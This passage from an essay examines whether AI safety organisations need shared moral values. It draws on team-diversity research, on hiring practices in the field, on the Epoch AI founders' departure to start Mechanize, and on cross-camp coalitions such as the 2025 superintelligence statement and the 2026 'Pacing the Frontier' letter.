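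Jehn and colleagues asked whether members agreed about what their group's task, goal or mission should be. By this measure, a Buddhist and a Catholic who both want the furniture to arrive intact and on time have the same values. Daniel would count as similar to his longtermist colleagues if they all thought their job was to prevent human extinction. The study therefore supports having a team agree on its mission, but it offers little evidence about whether the team needs a common moral theory.

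A removal crew can also see by the evening whether it has done a good job. But two members of an AI safety team could spend years saying they want the same thing before a decision revealed that they didn't.

### Fit predicts performance only weakly

Organisational psychologists have extensively studied "fit", the match between a person and a workplace. In *Consequences of Individuals’ Fit at Work*, Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005) gathered 172 studies with 836 effect sizes and distinguished fit with the job, the organisation, the work group and the supervisor. The distinction is useful here because a new director might share her staff's outlook but not her board's, or suit the organisation but be bad at the job.

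In these studies, people who fit their organisation tend to be more satisfied and more inclined to stay, but their work is only slightly better. *The use of person-organization fit in employment decision making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) combined 36 sets of results covering 5,377 people and estimated a correlation of 0.15 between fit and job performance.

A correlation of 1 would mean that fit predicted performance perfectly, and 0 that it didn't predict it at all. At 0.15, fit accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in performance (0.15²). If both measures follow a bell curve, an employer who always picked the better-fitting of two candidates would get the better performer about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The best fit out of ten candidates would, on average, be at about the 59th percentile of performance. That improvement is worth having if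 the employer can get it without giving up anything else, but an employer who rejected much more skilled people for it would probably end up with worse performers.

Supervisors may also give higher ratings to people who resemble them, in which case even 0.15 could be too high. But fit may matter more in a steering role than in the ordinary jobs studied, because steering work is much harder to check. The figure is an average over many kinds of work, so it can't show how much more fit matters in steering roles.

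Longer tenure among people who fit also has a downside, since it can make a team more uniform. Suppose half of a team fits and half doesn't, and that each year 10 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second leave. Even if the employer ignores fit when filling vacancies, so that half of the new recruits don't fit, the share of people who don't fit will fall from a half towards a quarter. Carla Zoe Cremer worried that effective altruism was becoming uniform because its leaders favoured people like themselves, but a team could also become uniform with neutral hiring, because the people who disagree are less happy and leave.

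### Political opponents on Wikipedia

Political opponents usually differ in moral views as well as factual beliefs, so teams that contain both sides are a better test of diverse values than removal crews. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) studied the volunteers who edited about 230,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science.

The researchers scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism or conservatism. They measured the polarisation of each article's team by the variance of its members' scores. An algorithm trained on editors' ratings placed each article in one of six quality categories.

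More polarised teams produced better articles, even after Shi and colleagues accounted for an article's length, its number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. Teams that leaned to either side on average produced worse ones. Raising the variance of a team's political leanings by 1 multiplied the odds of a higher quality category by almost 19 for political articles, and roughly doubled them for articles on social issues and science.

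The factor of 19 for political articles corresponds to a rise in a team's variance from 0 to 1. A variance of 1 is the highest the scale allows, and a team reaches it only if half of its members are at each extreme. Across all editors of political articles, the variance was 0.04. Raising a team's variance by that amount would have a small effect, improving the odds by about 12 percent for political articles (19^0.04 ≈ 1.12) and by 2 or 3 percent for the others.

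Shi and colleagues also examined the pages where editors discuss an article. Polarised teams argued more but made fewer toxic comments. Compared with the least polarised third of teams, the most polarised third covered a 5.6 percent narrower range of subjects and used a 23.4 percent more varied vocabulary. They also cited Wikipedia's rules more often, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and banning original research.

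Balance seems to have been important. Editors who fought alone against a like-minded group described bitter disputes, which often ended in bans. This is relevant to AI safety organisations because so few alignment researchers are conservatives. A policy team that hired a single conservative for diversity would put that person in the lone editor's position.

Wikipedia's rules also mattered. In the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, co-author James Evans said that Wikipedia works because people can appeal to the laws of their community. Without them, he expected shorter conversations, less collaboration and lower quality. Moderators can also reverse edits, lock pages and ban people. Most importantly, the rules describe what makes a good article, so a socialist and a libertarian can still agree that a sentence needs a source.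 A longtermist and a suffering-focused colleague have no comparable rulebook for judging research agendas, though a funder could write criteria that both accept.

The study has several weaknesses. The researchers could check the political scores against stated party for only 28 American editors, and the correlation was 0.35. The quality algorithm picks the right category 63 percent of the time, and because it was trained on editors' ratings, it may favour articles that look good to Wikipedians over accurate ones. The editors also chose to work together, and people who volunteer to argue with their opponents may be unusually patient. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that randomly assembled polarised teams might do no better than uniform ones.

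They think self-selection is less of a problem on Wikipedia because it has one article per topic and no serious rival. Anyone who wants to influence what the public reads about climate change has to deal with the people already editing the article on it. In AI safety, by contrast, a researcher who loses an argument about strategy can leave and start her own organisation, and a funder who shares her views may pay for it. The field may then contain plenty of disagreement, with very little inside each organisation.

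Several editors complained about having to persuade stubborn opponents of what seemed obvious. Earlier experiments cited by Shi and colleagues suggest that diverse teams can also underrate their work. A director therefore shouldn't judge a mixed team by how smoothly its meetings go, and should be just as wary of a uniform team's satisfaction with itself.

### Real dissent and staged dissent

Disagreement can help even when nobody is right. Suppose three members of a grant panel compare two proposals. The first has six strengths, but each member knows of only two, with no overlap between members. The second has three strengths, and every member knows of all three. Each member therefore counts two strengths against three and prefers the second proposal. If they pooled their information, they would choose the first. But because they all arrive preferring the second, they are likely to settle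 on it without sharing what they know.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave groups of three a hiring decision of this kind. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed at first did better, even if every member favoured a wrong candidate, because they discussed the evidence more thoroughly. Groups in which one member already favoured the right candidate did best.

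The participants disagreed about who was the best candidate, but they were all trying to find that person. Longtermists who had read different papers or talked to different applicants could get the same benefit. A team with different moral theories might not get it if everyone had read the same forum posts.

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers, which is cheaper than hiring people who really disagree. In experiments, Charlan Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt, each with colleagues, found that sincere dissent led groups to think more widely and look for more balanced information than staged dissent did. This supports ConcernedEAs' call for organisations to hire sincere dissenters. Staged dissent is still better than none, and a small organisation that can't hire anyone could ask an outside critic who holds the opposing view.

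### A theorem about diverse problem solvers

People who argue for diversity often cite a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, each possible solution *x* to a problem has a value *V*(*x*), and one solution is best. Each solver has a way of searching. She starts from some solution, improves it until she gets stuck, and passes it to the next person, who tries to improve it further. Hong and Page assume that:

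- everyone agrees on *V*, and nobody ever replaces a solution with a worse one;
- no solver can reach the best solution from every starting point;
- wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, at least one type of solver can improve on it.

The table illustrates this with two invented solvers and four plans, A to D, worth 1 to 4 points. It shows where each solver ends up.

| Starting plan | Ines stops at | Tom stops at |
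|---|---|---|
| A (1 point) | D | A |
| B (2 points) | D | B |
| C (3 points) | C | D |
| D (4 points) | D | D |

Averaged over the four starting points, Ines scores 3.75 and Tom 2.75, so she is the better solver. But two people who think exactly like Ines also score 3.75 working together, because both get stuck at C. Ines and Tom together always reach D and score 4.

Hong and Page proved a general version of this result, in which a sufficiently large group chosen at random from a large enough random pool of solvers will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. In a huge pool, the best individuals are many copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck in the same places. The random group is big enough to include somebody who can help wherever the others get stuck.

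The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumptions. The "best" group amounts to one person repeated, and the model assumes that somebody can always improve on a plan that isn't the best. Her criticism seems right. Employers don't choose between copies of one person and a group that can always find the best plan, and they can't use the theorem to decide whether to hire the ablest applicant or the most unusual one. It does give a clear example of how a weaker colleague can be worth more than a second copy of a strong one.

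The first assumption matters most for moral diversity. Suppose Tom has different values and thinks C is worth 4 points and D only 3. Whenever Ines reaches D, he moves the plan back to C, where she gets stuck, so the pair always ends at C. By Ines's standard that is worth 3 points, less than the 3.75 she would have scored alone. The theorem therefore supports teams with different methods only if they share a goal. Anyone using it to defend moral diversity would have to argue that the team's present goal is mistaken.

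### Teams that can't see their results

All these studies had some way to tell good work from bad. A delivery arrived on time, an article got a rating, or the experimenters knew who the best candidate was. In the theorem, solvers recognise an improvement as soon as they see one. People who steer AI safety work often can't recognise one, even when they have pooled everything they know. If Tom suggests replacing D with C and the team can't tell which is better, his different method may leave them with the worse option.

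The evidence for and against shared values is weaker when a team has no results to compare. A mixed team may argue without converging, and a uniform team may never discover that it is wrong. How much a dissenter helps then depends on whether the team can learn something useful before it decides. A security team can try to break into its own systems, and a laboratory can test a model before release. Someone who expects the system or model to fail has good reason to insist on the test. There is no similar test for a dispute about the value of people who might live in a million years.

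Irreversible mistakes make it more important to check first. In the example of the two research agendas, suppose the wrong one now loses 900 points instead of earning nothing. The pilot is then worth

(chance of being wrong) × (100 + 900)

The pilot's value to the leader who is 90 percent sure rises from 10 points to 100. That exceeds the 20 points needed to run it, so even a like-minded pair will now do so. But a pair who are 99.9 percent sure will value it at 1 point and go ahead without it. High stakes can replace dissent only if the team already doubts itself a little, and a uniform team may be too confident. A colleague who thought there was a 5 percent chance that the pair were wrong would value the pilot at 50 points, even if she shared all their moral values.

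Speed also matters when a mistake can't be undone. If a dangerous system starts to misbehave, the people in charge may have only hours to respond, and Van den Steen's model suggests that a team with shared beliefs would coordinate faster. An organisation can get some of the benefits of both disagreement and speed by debating its emergency plan in advance with people who expect the plan to fail, and by agreeing who will make the decisions in an emergency.

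## How AI safety organisations screen for shared values

An organisation that wants colleagues who share a goal but differ in their beliefs has to judge a stranger's goals from an application form and a few conversations. Recent interviews with people who hire for AI safety organisations suggest that many of them judge candidates' values partly by how well the candidates know the field and the people in it.

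### What employers look for

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, spoke to more than ten hiring managers at organisations working on technical research, policy and communications. The managers wanted people who could lead projects without much supervision and who cared deeply about AI risk. Few people have worked in the field for long, so they accept a strong record elsewhere if the candidate can explain in her own terms why the work matters. Their organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the pay at big technology companies, so they look for people who want more from a job than money.

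This is a test of mission alignment, and Daniel, who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive now, would pass it. BlueDot also claims that employers treat its free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, but it made this claim while advertising the course. The signal is ambiguous in any case, because someone may take the course mainly to get a job, while a nurse with two children may be just as motivated but not have 30 hours to spare.

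In 2026, two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety studied how organisations in the field hire for operations and management jobs. They approached about 20 organisations and based their initial findings on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from groups that work on governance or field-building. All but one respondent said or implied that they usually hired through personal connections, such as a departing colleague's recommendation. Completing a fellowship linked to effective altruism used to reassure employers about a newcomer's values. It now does so less reliably because AI safety is becoming less connected to that movement, and no other credential has clearly replaced these fellowships.

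The interviewees disagreed about how much alignment should count. Some put it first because it is much easier for new employees to learn about the field on the job than it is to make them care. Others put professional skill first. They thought that anyone applying for a job with such low pay and uncertain prospects had already shown commitment, and that further screening turned away good people. For operations jobs, employers relied mainly on work tests, whatever they thought about alignment.

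The interviewers also suspected that hiring managers confuse knowing little about AI safety with caring little about it. One organisation hired a senior professional with no experience in the field, who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. A reader doubted that many people could learn so quickly without a lot of individual mentoring.

### Testing for membership

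The same pair then did 25 more interviews, with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who ran organisations or matched candidates with jobs. Five people on the hiring side described values questions that mostly tested familiarity with the community: which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they knew the vocabulary. One person who matched candidates with jobs had to screen them for taste, judgement and a distinctive online presence, with no agreed definition of any of them.

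People learn a community's vocabulary by spending time in it, which they may do for reasons other than caring about its aims. Candidates can also learn what employers want to hear. One candidate described the same career differently depending on whether an employer seemed to prefer value alignment or competence. Employers therefore can't tell from a candidate's vocabulary or account of her career whether she is a longtermist, let alone how she would divide a budget.

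An invented example shows why such a screen can still seem to work. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, 100 from the community and 400 from outside. Sixty of the insiders and 100 of the outsiders really care about the mission. A vocabulary test passes 90 percent of insiders and 10 percent of outsiders, whether or not they care. A crude test of commitment passes 70 percent of the people who care and 30 percent of those who don't.

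| | No screen | Vocabulary test | Crude test of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 500 | 130 | 214 |
| Those who care about the mission | 160 | 64 | 112 |
| Outsiders who care about the mission | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Share who care | 32% | 49% | 52% |

The vocabulary test detects insiders, who are committed more often in this example. It therefore raises the share of committed applicants from 32 to 49 percent, which may lead the employer to believe that it detects commitment, but it rejects 90 of the 100 committed outsiders. The crude test produces a slightly better pool and keeps seven times as many of those outsiders. An employer who used the vocabulary test would probably never discover this, because it wouldn't see how the people it rejected would have performed.

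Experienced people from other fields are likely to be at a disadvantage. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. She replied that her work had often required decisions with too little information, as work at AI safety organisations does.

A lack of money or time also excludes people. Candidates often do unpaid or badly paid work to gain entry, and three interviewees could afford this but knew others who couldn't. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, says fellowships help people prove their commitment but tend to select for research skills, so an equally committed operations manager may have no similar way to prove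 it.

The interview sample is small, and the interviewers acknowledged that their own difficulties made them more likely to see a problem. People who have struggled to find work may also blame the process too readily. The evidence about vocabulary and events is harder to dismiss because it came from the hiring side.

### Why employers are cautious

Employers have reasons to rely on familiar names. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one interviewee said reviewers might spend 30 seconds on a CV. A CV is also easier to fake than a recommendation from a trusted colleague. Recruiters described CVs so closely tailored to the job that some applicants couldn't discuss the experience they had listed.

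Grantmaking shows why employers may choose alignment over experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so each has a lot of influence. It also reports that, according to one grantmaker, hiring usually means choosing between an inexperienced person who is aligned and an experienced outsider who may not be. Experienced people already in AI safety often have other important work. The grantmaker usually preferred the inexperienced person, because alignment and agency don't depend on experience and the rest can be learned.

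The grantmaker also thought that experience in political advocacy is worth less than it seems, since advocates get little feedback on which of their actions helped. That argument may also apply to experience in grantmaking. The review adds that this person had become a grantmaker early in their career.

Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Suppose a good hire adds 10 points of value a year and a bad one loses 30. An employer who must keep the hire for a full year should hire only someone with a better than 75 percent chance of being good. If the employer can dismiss a bad hire after three months, the loss falls to 7.5 points, and a 43 percent chance is enough. A commenter who had worked in financial and professional services said that firms there mostly accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled posts.

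But a trial period only catches problems that appear early. Many people in AI safety worry that a colleague might do good work for years and then use the skills and reputation she gained for something they consider harmful.

### Three researchers leave Epoch AI

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate the whole economy. All three came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies and forecasts AI progress, and Besiroglu had co-founded it in 2022. According to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), Barnett had already left Epoch, and the other two planned to stay about another month.

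The founders planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI systems could learn to do people's jobs. They thought that automating all labour would bring explosive growth, much higher living standards and goods nobody has yet imagined, and they wanted this as soon as possible. They also saw a large market, since the world pays its workers about $60 trillion a year. Barnett called the company a bet that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, not from "geniuses in a data center". Besiroglu argued that wages could rise in jobs that complement AI, and that people also receive income from rents, dividends and welfare.

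Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Other critics suspected that Epoch's research had been helping AI companies all along, and some took offence when Epoch publicly wished the founders well.

Much of the complaint was about money. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* gives the text of a $188,558 Open Philanthropy grant to Epoch, part of the funder's work on risks from advanced AI. Critics objected that money meant for safety had supported people who now wanted to speed AI up. Defenders answered that the funder had paid for AI research and received it. A critic who looked for evidence that the founders had started building job-automation tools while at Epoch found none.

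Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, had no plans to join Mechanize. He said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He put the chance that AI would be bad for humanity overall at 15 percent. He worried about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence, but not much about a violent AI takeover. On balance, he favoured faster development.

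Sevilla said that his opinions were not Epoch's and that its staff held "a plurality of views", which he considered important for working out what will happen. He wanted the research to be useful to people who disagreed with him. His examples were *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of rapid AI progress that rely heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagrees with them.

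He also wrote that he "selfishly" wanted his family and friends to benefit from AI, and that it might matter a great deal to his older relatives whether growth took off in 10 years or 20. He wouldn't wait 100 years to reduce the risk from 15 percent to 1 percent, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it made the risk a hundred times smaller.

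Some readers thought this showed too little concern for strangers. One argued that people whose work imposes risks on others should be impartial in that work, as a politician should be when voting on a law that affects her mother. Another replied that Sevilla couldn't speed up AI for his relatives alone, so he was weighing people alive now against future people. The reply seems mostly right, although older people have more to gain from faster AI than young people.

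Mechanize has since narrowed its focus to software engineering, though it still hopes to enable the automation of all valuable work. On its website, it describes selling reinforcement learning environments to leading AI laboratories. These are simulated tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, that grade an AI system's work so that the laboratory can train it to do better. TechBriefly's *Scale AI expands into RL environments for AI agents* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said that Mechanize was already working with Anthropic, though both companies declined to comment. If the sources were right, Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers, was helping to develop Mechanize's products.

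*Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, Distill Intelligence's page of company news, lists a $9.1 million investment in April 2026 that valued Mechanize at $500 million. Some people in the 2025 discussion had doubted that the company would matter much, since many start-ups with similar ambitions fail. The valuation suggests that its backers disagree, but it doesn't show how much Mechanize has sped up AI.

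### Whether a screen would have caught it

In *casebash's shortform*, Chris Leong (casebash) concluded that organisations needed to be more careful about whom they hire. He argued that the founders' departure damaged trust and would make it harder for their former employer to raise money, because funders would be less confident that its work did more good than harm.

One respondent argued that people had simply misunderstood Epoch and should have asked what it believed before assuming that everyone who works near AI safety is worried about extinction. The respondent added that funders should examine the whole organisation as well as its proposal, but conceded that Sevilla had published his fullest statement only that day, so earlier donors couldn't have read it.

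Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* introduces a podcast that had provided other clues. In it, Erdil and Barnett discuss why their forecasts for major milestones differ by a factor of two or three. One listener thought that by the end they were close to mocking the usual arguments about AI risk.

The gap between the founders and their critics looks mainly empirical. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument for them to answer. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a reader's response to their essay, explains that they expect safety research to succeed, rather than dismissing it. When Leong called the company's move into software engineering even more irresponsible than its original plan, a defender responded by predicting that automating software engineering was unlikely to set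 off a runaway acceleration in AI. Someone who held these beliefs could share all of the critics' moral values and still start the company.

The clearest evidence of a moral difference comes from Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch. The earlier calculations about delay suggest that anyone who counts mainly people alive now would refuse to wait a century. The three founders who left may be in a hurry for similar moral reasons, but they have said more about the benefits of automation than about how they weigh present and future people. A test for longtermism might therefore have flagged Sevilla without clearly identifying them.

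The founders' motives are harder to judge. One commenter listed three possibilities: the founders might think their work is harmful but do it for personal gain, they might have talked themselves into thinking it is good, or they might have reached that belief honestly. The commenter thought the first two were hard to reconcile with the founders' long history of expressing scepticism. Outsiders have a reason to suspect self-interest once a company is valuable, but an interviewer years earlier could hardly have detected it.

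All three would probably have passed a test of community membership. They knew the arguments about AI risk well, and Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on the EA Forum. Several people in the discussion thought these links had led others to assume that Epoch shared the community's concerns. Some supporters had apparently trusted insiders too much because they treated community membership as evidence of shared values, the same shortcut that leads employers to reject committed outsiders.

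Direct questions about forecasts would have worked better, at least with Barnett, who had been open about his views. But a forecasting organisation that turned people away for giving unwelcome forecasts would be much less useful to anyone who wanted the truth. No entry test could have caught Sevilla's change of mind, because it came after he started Epoch.

### Alternatives to screening

An employer who needs to know a candidate's priorities can give her a decision to make, such as the budget exercise suggested earlier for a survey of grantmakers. Two assessors could score each answer separately against written criteria, which should specify how much moral agreement the job requires. This would still favour people who have thought about such choices before, but it would test something they would do in the job.

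One person interviewed about hiring recommended learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took the same test of writing, analysis and communication, and those who passed could spend two paid years finding out whether government work suited them. AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, but several organisations could accept a shared test and split the cost of placements. The placements would let them see how newcomers behave before giving them a steering role.

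Written commitments can cover conduct that interviews cannot predict. Staff could agree to tell their employer when they start planning a company in the same field, to withdraw from projects that might benefit it, and not to take unpublished data or tests with them. One critic wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks, a question a licence can settle in advance. A promise never to work on AI capabilities would be much harder to enforce. In California, where many AI companies operate, most non-compete agreements are void. Such a promise would also penalise people who honestly change their minds.

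Funders can attach conditions to grants. In early 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, and an organisation's views can change a lot in that time. One commenter asked whether an organisation should return unspent money, or pass it to another charity, if its donors wouldn't have given had they known how its views would change. Another asked whether, by that reasoning, 80,000 Hours would owe refunds for deciding to concentrate on AI. Without a written agreement, it is unclear which changes would require a refund. Funders could use a grant letter to state the purpose of the money, list the changes the organisation must report, and specify what happens to any unspent money.

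Paying in instalments makes this easier. If a funder pays a $900,000 grant in three yearly parts and the organisation changes direction in the fourteenth month, $300,000 is still unpaid. But instalments make the organisation less secure, because its staff can't be sure of their third year's salary and the funder has more power over them. A funder could reduce this insecurity by promising a few months' pay whatever happens.

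Disclosure would have helped most in the Epoch case. Sevilla said he had tried to be open, but that he had often changed his mind and explaining every change took time. An organisation could instead publish a short statement each year of its aims and the range of its staff's opinions on a few questions. These could include how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and whether staff want AI development to slow down. Anonymous answers would protect junior staff in all but the smallest teams.

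Disclosure fails if a funder withdraws its money whenever a director reports new doubts, because other directors then have a reason to keep quiet or stop looking for evidence. The funder would do better to make a forecasting grant depend on things the organisation controls, such as publishing its methods, correcting its errors and declaring its staff's financial interests.

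## Working with governments, companies and the public without shared values

People who steer AI safety work need cooperation from senators, rival companies and voters, few of whom will ever share the field's moral views. A funder can set conditions for its grantees in a grant letter, but it can't do that with these groups. Lawyers and philosophers have long studied how people cooperate without shared moral views, and two recent coalitions on AI offer a rough test of their ideas.

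### Agreeing on what to do, but not why

Judges may disagree about every deep moral question and still have to decide cases together. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how they agree on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, and offer no more theory than the case needs. When they disagree about an abstract principle, they turn to something more specific. Sunstein thought this habit helps keep societies stable and lets people with different beliefs show each other respect.

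Suppose a legislature is considering a rule requiring an outside laboratory to test every new AI system for its ability to help someone make a pathogen. Daniel, who wants to protect people alive now, supports the rule, and so does his longtermist colleague. A senator supports it because she fears terrorists, and a company supports it because it already pays for such tests and wants its rivals to pay too. They can all work to pass the rule without discussing future generations.

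The philosopher John Rawls wanted a more lasting kind of agreement, an overlapping consensus, in which people with incompatible religions and philosophies accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that rests on self-interest and lasts only while circumstances favour it. Two churches may tolerate each other because neither is strong enough to win. If each also believes that persecution is wrong, the peace should survive when one gains a majority.

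Sunstein's judges can therefore agree on a result while disagreeing about principles, whereas Rawls's citizens share the principles but disagree about what justifies them. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also discusses agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, that people can write into a constitution without agreeing on what those formulas require.

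In AI policy, the pathogen rule would be the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. A shared belief that nobody may gamble with everyone's lives without their consent would be closer to the kind Rawls describes. If two companies agreed to slow down only because neither was ahead, their agreement would be a modus vivendi, and the first to gain a long lead might drop it.

### How such agreements fail

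*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to the split between people worried about AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about more advanced systems. It recommends this approach where a disagreement looks hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent. Its examples include rules for military AI and measures against disinformation. Both groups might also support restricting technology that lets authorities manipulate what citizens believe, the first group to protect people's autonomy today and the second to stop a regime from imposing its values permanently.

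The evidence offered that unity helps is historical. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s agreed closely on concrete goals, won over important officials and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such missiles. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. Both accounts are plausible, but a few selected cases can't show that agreement caused the different outcomes.

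Stix and Maas acknowledged the drawbacks. People who skip the underlying dispute may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly when a new question comes up. Agreeing too early on one policy may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. And a carelessly worded agreement may commit people only to a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", which hides their differences without producing any action.

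Daniel and his longtermist colleague could easily make this mistake. Both would support a pause in AI development now, but on the earlier figures he would want to end it after about three years and she after about 33. If they agree to pause "until AI is safe", they will discover in the fourth year that they meant different things. If they instead agreed to pause for two years and then vote again, both would know what they had agreed to.

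### A ban that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it.

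The signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also signed. The Center for AI Safety put the number of signatories at over 50,000 and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. According to CyberScoop, the fears behind the statement ranged from unemployment and loss of human dignity to national security and threats to humanity's existence. Bannon and Rice presumably rank these fears differently, but they didn't have to discuss that before signing.

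The signatories left a lot open. Suppose 80 percent of AI researchers thought a design was safe and the other 20 percent thought it had a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Some signatories might call that a broad consensus, while a longtermist would probably be horrified. The sentence also doesn't specify who would measure public support or enforce the ban in other countries.

Some researchers at the leading AI companies signed the statement, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that such statements are too vague to turn into policy. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against a related proposal. He called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are large, and that companies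 can build it safely.

The United States has not adopted the ban. The statement showed that people from opposed political camps would publicly support a strong measure, but a government would have had to settle most of what the signatories left open before it could put the ban into law.

### A request from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier*, published by employees of AI companies on 28 July 2026, asked for much less. It warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose control of the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

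The letter began with 1,171 signatures and had 1,324 within days. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The signatories gave different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote about humanity's survival. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote about the liberties of the free world and the prosperity of all, and Laura Weidinger of Google wanted technology to serve the public interest. Neel Nanda, who leans towards person-affecting views, thought that having the option of changing pace was obviously good. Robert O'Callahan, who introduces himself on his blog as a Christian, explained in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agreed with the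 statement.

Ball, who had since joined OpenAI, also signed. He didn't know whether anyone would ever need to slow AI down, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan to do so. His objection to the earlier statement evidently didn't apply to preparing for a decision that others could make later.

The letter deliberately uses the word "pace." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the policy specialist Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many signatories and said they didn't want a pause. But Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed promised to fight any permanent pause. The two agreed on building a way to slow AI development but not on when to use it.

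Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, welcomed the letter but thought its wording hid the danger. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean systems that break into other companies' computers, while many signatories meant human extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and wise, because asking for the power to "stop" would have lost many signatures. Both seem right, since the wording recruited more people but left voters less well informed about what those people feared.

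xAI's employees were conspicuously absent. Across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI staff, only about 4 percent had signed by the first evening, although a missing signature may mean only that someone was busy. And agreement on pacing didn't carry over to other questions. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic had declined to sign an industry letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, only days before its leaders signed this one.

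### What people meant by "pacing"

By September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had all called for pacing the development of frontier AI. When people began to say what they wanted, it became clear that they disagreed.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for federal legislation. They include mandatory testing, a regulator able to block dangerous models, and independent assessors with the same access as employees. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic had already delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

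A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America can keep its lead while running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the computing power used for it, because its real advantage is in computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion, partly because Chinese companies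 learn so much from American models that they would slow down too.

Stix and Maas predicted this brittleness, but moral views did little to cause it. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, and Parrack's argument depends on how China would respond. A coalition that shared one moral theory would have split over the same questions.

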